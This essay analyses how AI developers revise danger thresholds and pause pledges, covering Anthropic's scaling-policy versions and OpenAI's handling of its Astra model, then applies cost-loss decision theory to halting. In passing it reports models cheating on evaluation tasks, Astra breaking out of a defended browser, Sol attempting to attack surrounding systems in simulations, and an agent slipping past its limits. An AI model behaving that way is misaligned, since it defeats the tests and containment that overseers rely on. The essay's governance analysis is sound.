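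AI models in 2023 could do little on their own. METR's January 2026 table lists GPT-4, released in March 2023, with a time horizon of three and a half minutes. Anthropic's first condition concerned models that could copy themselves. A model would reach ASL-3 if it succeeded half the time on a list of tasks a program would need to complete to gather resources and survive unaided. The company mentioned AI that does AI research only in its guesses about ASL-4.

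The policy also included a plan for the situation the imaginary laboratory faced in October. If a model triggered a test, staff would pause training and find out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had been, they would write new tests and publish an updated policy before resuming training. Lakatos would not have called such a revision a patch, because the company had planned for it.

Anthropic also ruled out relaxing its own standards on the ground that other companies' language models already posed a catastrophic risk. It could imagine loosening them in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments.

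### How the threshold for AI research moved

In October 2024, Anthropic set its first binding threshold for AI that does AI research, in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold's wording has changed several times since.

| Version | Threshold | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speeds up scaling | At least ASL-3 security, probably more, and a written case about the risk of misaligned goals |
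| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds | For the entry-level researcher, ASL-3 security and the written case. For the speed-up, at least ASL-4 security and probably the written case too |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | The company's own projects on security, monitoring and testing. Security against the strongest attackers becomes a recommendation to the whole industry |
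| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to speed up further | As in February |

ASL-3 security should stop criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, and ASL-4 security should stop states. A model has misaligned goals if it pursues something its developers did not intend.

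Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also demoted the self-copying threshold to a checkpoint that would only prompt more testing. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out the threats, and that it no longer thought self-copying abilities at the original level called for ASL-3 safeguards. Outsiders could see the change but couldn't check the reason for it, which was a judgement about how dangerous such a model would be.

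The other change replaced fixed tests with a burden of proof. Staff now had to make the case that a model was well below each threshold, and if they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests may miss a danger or raise the alarm too early. Outsiders no longer had a definite score to check. But under this rule the imaginary laboratory could not have carried on merely because its test was unsound, since an unsound test cannot show that a model is harmless either. In May 2025 Anthropic applied the rule to biological weapons, switching on ASL-3 protections although it was not sure that its models needed them.

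Anthropic (2026) still lists, on its page of policy updates, the lapses it admitted when it published version 2.0. Staff finished one round of tests three days late. They also replaced the policy's placeholder tasks without amending the policy, although its wording arguably required an amendment. The company judged the risk minimal and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Lakatos asked for this kind of public record, and a laboratory that wanted to hide its failures would be unlikely to publish one.

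Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) defined a dramatic speed-up as two years' growth in effective compute within one year. The company estimated that effective compute, which combines computing power with better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' growth would be 35², or roughly a thousandfold. It also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below, saying that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels. It promised instead to reconsider all thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It activated ASL-3 protections within two months, so the commitment would have fallen due shortly after it was dropped. In February 2026 the company still described its higher levels as largely undefined.

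A footnote in version 2.1 also brought back the excuse that Anthropic had ruled out in 2023. If a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own protections because this would add little to the total risk. It would then publicly acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate. An attentive reader could therefore have known by March 2025 that the pledge to pause depended on what rivals did.

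### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 2.1 counted a model as below the research thresholds if it could not do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. On METR's January 2026 figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's best model when version 2.1 came out, had a time horizon of one hour. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of more than five hours, so the check could hardly have worked by then.

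On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR later estimated the model's horizon at about twelve hours. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for its strongest models.

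Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) compared the results with its hopes from 2023. The policy had pushed the company to build better filters against requests about weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But the thresholds had not created agreement about the risks, because models approached them without clearly crossing them. In biology, for example, models passed most of the quick tests, which showed neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. A longer laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. Governments had also moved slowly, and some protections were probably beyond any single company. A report from the RAND research institute described the highest level of security for models as "currently not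 possible".

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic retained its pledge to pause in a conditional form. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) applies the pledge only to models that the company itself has concluded are past the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained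 the risk, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. In other cases it need not delay, although it would "strongly consider" doing so. A higher research threshold therefore also postpones when the pledge applies.

Critics concentrated on the pledge. Semafor (February 2026) titled its report *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and Transformer called its own *The end of voluntary pauses*. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, was more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thought being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that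 it might, but granted that readers could easily think the company had bound itself. Readers had reason to think so, because Anthropic had advertised the pledge as the policy's most notable feature.

### The verdict available in February

On 24 February an outsider could compare the versions and see, without hindsight, that Anthropic had turned a promise to pause into one that depended on its rivals. Lakatos's test does not apply to this change, because a promise is not a prediction. Two of the three reasons the company gave, slow governments and protections that no company can provide alone, concern what it can reasonably promise, not how dangerous its models are. "Withdrawn" describes the pledge better than "broken", since the first policy allowed for amendments and the company announced this one openly, but people who had relied on the pledge could no longer do so.

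An outsider could also see that Anthropic had removed the threshold for the entry-level researcher two weeks after reporting that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out. The timing looks bad, but crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and a written case about misaligned goals, much of which its sabotage report supplied. Version 3.0 recommends that all leading developers argue that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage. Anthropic expected to meet that standard itself but gave no guarantee. Removing the threshold therefore let the company escape little in practice, though it replaced a duty with an expectation.

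The next step mattered more, because under version 2.1 a model that dramatically sped up scaling would have required security that could stop a state, while under version 3.0 Anthropic only recommends such security to the industry as a whole. Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels, instead of defining them so loosely that compliance would be easy. That is more honest than a loose definition, but it has much the same effect on the company's obligations.

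Another defect was visible on the day. Anthropic wrote that it could not yet give specific details of the tests that would show when a model had crossed a threshold. Without a test for an alarm condition, outsiders have to rely on the company's own conclusion. Anthropic did suggest that earlier, more easily measured thresholds might be sensible, but it had just removed an earlier threshold, the entry-level researcher.

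In February nobody outside the company could yet tell whether Opus 4.6 really was below the old threshold, whether the new threshold would stay fixed, or whether the company would keep its other new commitments. A careful judge would have recorded the pledge as withdrawn and the change of threshold as undecided.

### The verdict available now

Anthropic has reworded the threshold twice since February. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it explained that it meant a doubling in the overall pace of AI progress, not a doubling of researchers' productivity, which would be easier to reach. Anthropic describes this as a clarification on its updates page, but the policy's changelog includes the phrase "some substantive changes".

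Version 3.4, on 8 July, excludes a further case, in which progress is steady or slowing but would be much slower without AI tools. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because the trend could be expected to continue, not accelerate. By July the company had also added a separate trigger, the replacement of its whole research staff. In March 2025 it had been enough for a model to replace one junior researcher.

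Each rewording is reasonable on its own, and the company admits that the threshold has proved hard to define. But each change excluded a case that a reader of the previous version might have counted, and neither came with a forecast. The July reasoning does imply that progress will not speed up sharply while AI is only making up for slowdowns elsewhere. The evidence so far is consistent with this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in September 2026 that its index of the best models' abilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the index suddenly rose twice as fast, the July reasoning would have failed, and the alarm would come only as the acceleration began. The company can also act on an expected doubling, which would give more warning, but it has not published what would lead it to expect one.

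The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons shows the timing problem more clearly. In February it covered a model that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In version 3.3, on 26 May, Anthropic changed this to a model that can replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. It also lowered the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19, so the new threshold is harder to meet on capability but easier to meet on damage.

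Two weeks later, in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Under the February wording, that finding would have come close to crossing it, though the weapons might not have been damaging enough. Anthropic may have had good reasons for changing the condition, but it did so when the model must have been nearly ready. Anyone who compared the two wordings with the system card could have noticed this in June.

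Some later evidence favours Anthropic. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led under 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August. The February figure supports the ruling on Opus 4.6, since a model that could do all of a junior researcher's work would probably have led a larger share. But Anthropic used its own models to make the estimates, and what a company lets a model do is an imperfect guide to what the model could do. The August figure raises the question of whether a current model would cross the old entry-level threshold, which Anthropic no longer has to answer.

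The company's conduct also deserves some credit. In April it warned that it might pause even when the policy did not require it, and in August it paused some of its testing and training. It had also promised not to lower the goals in its new safety plan just because it could not reach them, and by April it had met two of them. But those two goals, launching some research projects and finishing an internal report, were easy, and an official who weighted predictions by difficulty would give little credit for them.

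In October 2026, a judge could repeat the February verdict on the pledge, but she would be less patient about the threshold. It was not clear until July that the new wording would change, so calling it evasive in February would have been a guess. Now she can forecast that Anthropic will probably reword the threshold again before it announces that a model has crossed it. She should withdraw that forecast if the company publishes a test for the threshold and leaves both the test and the threshold unchanged when its next major model arrives. A sensible review date would be 8 July 2027, a year after the latest change, when she can also check whether progress stayed as steady as the July reasoning implies.

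## Acting before the verdict is in

A judge who plans to review her verdict on Anthropic in July 2027 still has to decide how to treat the company's models until then. The director of the imaginary laboratory has the same problem in October. She does not know whether her staff were right to discount four of the twelve passes, and an auditor may need months to find out. She can still decide whether to halt, because that decision depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm a halt would prevent and what would be lost by halting.

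### When a step is worth its cost

Weather forecasters have studied this kind of decision since the 1920s, and Richardson derives their basic rule in *Predictability and economic value*. A step costs C whether or not the harm comes, and averts a loss L if it does. Not taking it leads to an average loss of pL, where p is the probability of the harm. The step is therefore worth taking when pL is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L. Richardson cites an estimate of 0.125 for C/L in gritting winter roads. On that figure, a council should grit whenever the chance of ice is above one in eight, and it will often grit when no ice forms.

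Suppose that scaling up a model with the dangerous capability would cause an expected loss of 100, in some unit, and that a halt costs 20, so C/L is 0.2. Before the test, the probability of danger was 0.10, so a halt would have cost 20 to avoid an expected loss of 10. After the pass, the probability is 0.33 and the expected loss is 33, so the director should halt, even though the staff's complaint about the test is probably correct. If an audit later proves them right, halting will still have been the better choice on the evidence she had in October.

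A revision can also be an evasion when no halt is needed. Suppose the laboratory raised its pass mark purely to please investors, but its model is so weak that the probability of danger is only 0.04. Critics should condemn the revision, but a halt would cause five times the loss it could be expected to prevent.

The two questions are separate, but the answer to one can affect the answer to the other. If the auditor confirms that the test was unsound, the probability of danger falls to 0.17, and the director should resume. If the auditor finds the test sound, the model certainly has the capability, given the example's assumptions. Halting for good would cost 20, while halting only if the audit finds the test sound has an expected cost of about 17, provided no harm occurs during the audit. The audit is worth doing because it could put the probability of danger on either side of 0.2. If C/L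 were 0.1, the director should halt whatever the auditor found, so she would have no reason to wait.

People who disagree about the test can often agree on whether to halt. Under the seven sets of starting assumptions tried earlier, the probability of danger after the pass ranged from 0.04 to 0.82, but it exceeded the 0.2 threshold for halting in six of them, up from one before the pass. In two of those six it was only 0.22, so if halting had slightly greater downsides, the threshold would be higher and people would disagree again.

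### What the rule assumes

The simplest form of the rule assumes that the step gives complete protection. Richardson relaxes this by dividing the cost by the part of the loss that the step would prevent. If a halt would prevent only half of the laboratory's possible loss, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and a probability of 0.33 no longer justifies the halt. At 0.33, a halt that costs 20 has to prevent at least 60 per cent of the loss. Anthropic's argument for tying its pledge to its rivals' conduct is partly a claim about this percentage, since a company that stops alone may prevent very little. Anyone who makes that argument should estimate the percentage and explain the estimate.

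The rule also assumes that a person cares only about average results over many decisions. Most people would rather pay a little more on average than risk ruin, and Richardson shows that such people should act at a lower probability than C/L. This seems right for a catastrophe, since there may be no later decisions to average it over.

Forecasters can correct their probabilities against a long record of past forecasts, but nobody has such a record for dangerous AI models. The director's 0.33 is therefore a reasoned guess, and the rule cannot improve it.

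The assumption that matters most in the laboratory's case is that Richardson's user both pays for the protection and suffers the loss. The laboratory would pay for the halt, but the public would suffer most of the loss. If a tenth of the loss fell on the laboratory, its private ratio of cost to loss would be 20 to 10, and halting would never be worthwhile for it, even if it were certain of the danger. An honest director could therefore apply the rule correctly to her company's accounts and keep scaling. Either she has to count everybody's losses, or someone who does has to make the decision.

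### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that whether evidence is good enough cannot be a purely technical question, although the laboratory's staff may say that it is and that they should settle it. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept or reject one must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

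The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis would involve a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and let other people decide. In one of his examples, a batch of polio vaccine may be safe enough for animals but not for children. A scientist who simply accepts that the vaccine is safe has chosen a standard without knowing who will receive it.

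Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports that the probability is 0.33 has accepted a hypothesis about the probability, and had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, added in 2000 that such decisions come up throughout a study. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver from dioxin research and reported different numbers of tumours because many cases were borderline. METR made a comparable choice when it decided to count cheated tasks as failures. That rule gives lower estimates, so it makes false alarms rarer and missed alarms more common. Philosophers still dispute whether the argument applies even to perfect scientists, the question Dressel takes up, but the people who test AI models are not perfect and have to make these choices every week.

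Douglas argues in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that people may demand more or less evidence depending on how bad a mistake would be, but may not treat what they want as evidence. So a laboratory may not believe whatever suits it. The director may require stronger proof of safety because a missed alarm would be terrible, but she may not let the expense of a halt make her think it more likely that the model cheated.

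Jeffrey's division of labour is still useful for AI, even if it is never complete. An evaluator can publish a probability along with the choices behind it, such as how it scored cheating, and an official can apply a threshold that reflects the public's losses. If a laboratory announces only that its model "has not reached the threshold", outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence was weak or the required standard was high.

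### Precaution

Some people would appeal to the precautionary principle instead of doing the arithmetic. The 1992 Rio Declaration states that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This is sensible but weak, because it does not specify which measures to take. Stronger versions forbid anything that might cause serious harm. Critics answer that precautions can also cause serious harm, so a strong version may forbid both an activity and the precaution against it.

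Daniel Steel, a philosopher who defends the principle, tries to avoid both faults in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). In his version, people state how severe the harm is, how much evidence of it they require and which precaution should follow, then check that the precaution is proportionate. To be proportionate, a precaution must be consistent, meaning that the same standards do not also count against it, and efficient, meaning that it is the least costly of the consistent precautions.

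For example, the director might adopt the standard that her laboratory should not scale a model if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe. She must then ask whether a halt could plausibly cause one too, for instance by leaving the lead to a developer with no safeguards. If it could, her standard gives no guidance, and she has to ask for better evidence on both sides or choose a different precaution. Arguments about pausing AI often fail Steel's requirement because each side accepts a bare possibility as evidence for its own fear and demands proof of the other's.

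Steel's approach does not require an estimate of the probability of danger, which helps when nobody trusts the estimate. But people can then disagree about which dangers are plausible. The arithmetic and Steel's principle are best used together, because a halt that only one of them supports probably depends on a questionable input.

### The old condition stays in force

A simple rule for the period of the audit is to keep the January condition in force until someone without a stake in the outcome has reviewed its replacement. Under this rule, the laboratory halts, because the model completed twelve tasks and the threshold was ten. It resumes if the reviewer accepts that the model cheated to get the four passes and that the new test is at least as good a guide to the danger as the old one.

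The rule requires no verdict on anyone's motives, because it treats honest and evasive laboratories alike. It also gives laboratories a reason to speed up the review. A laboratory that may keep scaling during a review gains from delay and may be slow to hand over its records, but one that has to halt will want the reviewer to have them promptly.

The old condition may still be bad. Keeping it in force delays the laboratory by perhaps a month if its complaint is sound, while dropping it could mean scaling a dangerous model for as long as the dispute lasts. A reviewer can deal with an obvious fault, such as a misprint in the threshold, in an afternoon.

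A laboratory that makes its own condition stricter need not wait for a review, because nobody else needs protection from the change. Many revisions, such as Anthropic's May change to its threshold for biological weapons, are stricter in one respect and looser in another. In those cases, the safest course is to let either the old or the new version trigger the protective step until the review is over.

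The alarmed researchers should have to wait too. They want governments to halt training as soon as a model can recognise a test, which would put a new duty on other people. Until that condition has been reviewed, their January condition still applies, and it has not been met because no tester has seen a model try to escape. So in October the laboratory halts because it promised to, and the researchers' new demand does not yet bind anyone.

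Finding a reviewer is the hard part. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the company's alarm conditions, a group of OpenAI's own leaders makes a recommendation on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group may ask for outside opinions but does not have to. A reviewer whom the laboratory chooses and pays also has a stake in the outcome. A regulator could appoint one instead, but few governments have the staff, and keeping the old condition in force during a year-long review would be intolerable.

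*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* would go further and hold companies to conditions they would have written years ago. The rule proposed here applies only to conditions that someone actually wrote, so it has the weakness of rewarding a company for writing nothing.

### Cheaper steps and temporary ones

A complete halt is only one of the director's options. Each option has its own cost and protects against a different share of the loss, so each has its own threshold. The figures below are invented, with the possible loss still set at 100.

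| Step | Cost | Loss it would prevent | Threshold | Average gain at 0.10 | Average gain at 0.17 | Average gain at 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor everything the model does | 2 | 30 | 0.07 | +1 | +3 | +8 |
| Also cut it off from outside networks | 8 | 60 | 0.13 | −2 | +2 | +12 |
| Halt | 20 | 100 | 0.20 | −10 | −3 | +13 |

Monitoring was worth its cost even before the test, but a halt was not. After the pass, a halt is the best of the three options, but only slightly, and isolation would do nearly as well at less than half the cost. If the auditor then confirms that the test was unsound, the director should lift the halt and keep the monitoring. She never has to choose between treating the model as dangerous and treating it as harmless.

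Reversible steps are worth more when she expects to learn something soon. Suppose that halting for the two-month audit means a loss of 2, and that a tenth of the possible loss, or 10, would come from scaling during those months. At a probability of 0.33, scaling through the audit would then mean an average loss of 3.3, so she should pause even if she expects the audit to clear the model.

A temporary step needs a stated end. Otherwise the laboratory may lift the pause when a rival releases something, or its critics may insist that the pause continue whatever the auditor finds. Deleting a model is hard to undo, and so is publishing it, because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. The director should therefore demand the strongest evidence before doing either.

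### Writing the steps down in advance

If-then commitments set the response to a test result before the result arrives. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's primer on them, explains why a passed test nearly always leads to a dispute. The ideal test for biological weapons would give a model to capable people without the relevant expertise, see whether they could make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that test safely, and a version with a harmless substitute is still slow and expensive. Most tests have therefore been much easier than the real task, such as questions about biology. A model that fails them is probably a long way from the danger, but a pass shows only that the tests can no longer rule the danger out.

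Karnofsky's remedy is a buffer, so that the protective step begins when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present. The imaginary laboratory could have written in January that it would isolate any model that completed six tasks and halt at ten. In October, the model would still have had eight passes after the staff discounted the four suspect ones. Eight would have been enough for isolation, so the dispute about cheating would have affected only the halt. When a condition has several steps, the people who set it have less to gain from winning an argument about the score.

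Karnofsky also wrote that it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous capability. A commitment to halt until the danger is ruled out would therefore mean halting forever. He considered such commitments unsuitable for harms that build up through many small incidents, and thought people would do better to notice those harms and respond.

### OpenAI's decision about Astra

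OpenAI had to apply its own commitment in August 2026. The company had said in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, that it would develop a model further only if the risk left after its safeguards was "high" or below. The 2025 framework reworded the rule for the top level, called Critical, to require OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguard and security standards good enough for a Critical model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

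On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and expert opinion. OpenAI evidently meant that the evidence was strong enough to act on. Taken literally, the phrase applies to almost any model, as Karnofsky's remark implies, yet OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

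The company paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, monitored every use of the model as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test it. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the two-week pause in training to the Hugging Face attack as well as to Astra, so the evidence about Astra does not fully explain the pause. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened, which is a reason for closer monitoring regardless of what Astra could do.

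OpenAI also introduced a rule that applies the same reasoning on a scale of minutes. If its monitors report that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, the teams on duty receive an alert. Unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the report is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if no one has proved that the model misbehaved. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

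In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical after all. Part of its evidence came from a problem much like the imaginary laboratory's. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in training. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra did far better on it than Sol, and while doing so discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also watched Astra break out of a well-defended browser and take control of an operating system. The August restrictions were in place before OpenAI announced its verdict.

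The August steps would have been defensible even if the new test had cleared Astra, because they were partial and easy to undo, and the possible harm was large. OpenAI published no probability, so outsiders can't check the decision against a threshold, but it is hard to think of a plausible probability at which monitoring and isolating the model would have been excessive.

One weakness is that OpenAI judged its own model, safeguards and compliance. Another is that it did so under a framework that it had said in 2025 it expected to update before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting that framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The halting rule required OpenAI only to specify its standards, which a company can do before meeting them, although elsewhere the framework promised safeguards that would sufficiently reduce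 the risk during development. A reviewer without a stake in the outcome could have said in August whether the rule for Critical models already applied. OpenAI left that open for twenty-five days, and by the time it called Astra Critical, it also considered the safeguards sufficient for release.

OpenAI at first restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed requests, so about one in twelve got through, while Sol refused 59 per cent. In simulations based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. All these figures are OpenAI's own. The agent that slipped past its limits on 20 September shows why safeguards that look sufficient when restrictions are lifted also need a review date.

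### When most alarms are false

Anyone who follows the cost-loss rule will raise many false alarms. If the director halts every time the probability of danger is 0.33, two in three halts will turn out to be unnecessary, and people may stop listening to the warnings.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) examine this problem using Aesop's shepherd boy. They estimate that answering his cry costs six villagers an hour's work, at $10 each, and that a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each. C/L is then 0.1, so the boy was right to cry wolf at a probability of 10 per cent. Up to nine cries in ten might be false at that threshold, but the villagers stopped responding after two or three.

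To allow for such villagers, Roulston and Smith assume in their simplest model that the share of people who heed a warning rises in step with the probability at which forecasters issue it, and that forecasts of every probability are equally common. When protection costs very little compared with the loss, the best threshold is about 58 per cent, close to the 60 per cent that the British weather service used for its early warnings of severe weather. With the laboratory's ratio of 0.2, their formula gives exactly 60 per cent. Warning the public at 33 per cent would then do more harm than good in the long run, because people would ignore later warnings.

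Roulston and Smith's result comes from a model, and studies of real tornado warnings disagree with it. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of warnings that were false alarms raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. They found that longer warning times and fewer false alarms saved lives to about the same extent, so forecasters could not gain by trading one for the other.

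JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reached a different result in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. About three in four US tornado warnings are false, but residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The real share of false alarms in their county did not predict whether they said they took shelter. Simmons and Sutter measured casualties rather than reported behaviour, so both studies may be right. The casualty figures deserve more weight, because people tend to exaggerate their own caution.

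The objection is serious for public alarms, but it has much less force against a director who halts her own training run, because she does not need strangers to believe her. An official who warns the whole country should probably wait for a higher probability or, better, publish the probability itself. Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who gives only a yes or a no makes hidden assumptions about how much listeners have at stake and how many false alarms they will tolerate. Someone told that the chance is one in three has less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens.

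Even so, a company's investors and staff can tire of halts, as the villagers tired of the boy who cried wolf. The less disruptive steps in the table reduce this problem, since few people resent monitoring that finds nothing.

### Stakes large enough to justify anything

The threshold C/L shrinks as the possible loss grows. If the loss is a million times the cost of a halt, a probability of more than one in a million is enough to justify halting. Someone who believes AI could kill everyone can therefore justify almost any measure against it. The test then becomes irrelevant, because by this reasoning the laboratory should have halted in January.

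This is partly correct. If the director believes that scaling has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, she should not wait for a model to complete ten tasks. Her alarm condition was useful only because she thought the loss would be large, but not that large. People who disagree about halting may agree about the test, and they would save time by comparing their estimates of C and L.

The objection works against tiny probabilities that nobody can support. The same arithmetic would let a critic claim a one-in-a-million chance that the halt itself leads to disaster, for instance through a war over who controls the technology. Whether the two guesses cancel out would depend on made-up numbers. Steel's consistency requirement rules out accepting a bare possibility as a reason for one side but not the other. A practical policy is to act on a probability only when someone can point to a mechanism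 and to evidence that would have been different without it. The laboratory's 0.33 meets that standard because it rests on a score that a weak model would have been less likely to get. No test result will ever determine whether a one-in-a-million threshold is met, so the threshold cannot guide someone deciding which tests to run.

### Weak conditions and the cost of delay

When a rule has strict consequences, the people writing it have a reason to make it weak. If passing ten tasks means a halt until an outsider has finished a review, a shrewd laboratory will set the threshold at nineteen in January, or define the tasks so vaguely that no model can be shown to have passed. The incentive also affects how staff interpret results. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued in February that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that would have triggered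 very costly protections or a pause.

Karnofsky's change of mind makes the objection harder to dismiss. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls that the original idea was to make companies hurry to prepare safeguards, which took only enough commitment to make falling short embarrassing. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi's critical essay about trust in the company, Karnofsky had come to think by February 2026 that the strategy of specific commitments was a mistake, and he preferred ambitious goals. But falling short is embarrassing only when the target is definite, so a goal that a company may redefine without a review will have little of the effect he wanted.

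A laboratory has less incentive to hide results when the first step is mild. It has hardly any reason to hide six passes if they lead only to isolation and an audit, and the audit then makes it harder to hide ten. Someone outside should also review the first version of a condition, because the rule that protects old conditions would otherwise keep a weak one in force for years. The objection is strongest for this first review, since the reviewer has no earlier version for comparison.

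Delay also does harm that a company's accounts do not show. OpenAI argued in August that models like Astra should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, so each week of delay might leave a hospital or a power company exposed to a flaw Astra would have found. A halt at a careful laboratory may drive talented staff and customers to a careless one. C should include these harms, because a director who counted only lost revenue would halt too readily.

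But the losses from delay grow with its length, so they are a stronger objection to an open-ended halt than to a two-week pause. They also depend on what the pause stops. OpenAI could let selected defenders use Astra's advanced abilities while withholding them from everyone else, which kept some of the benefit. Someone who opposes a pause because of these losses should say which part of the work must go on, and accept the pause for the rest.
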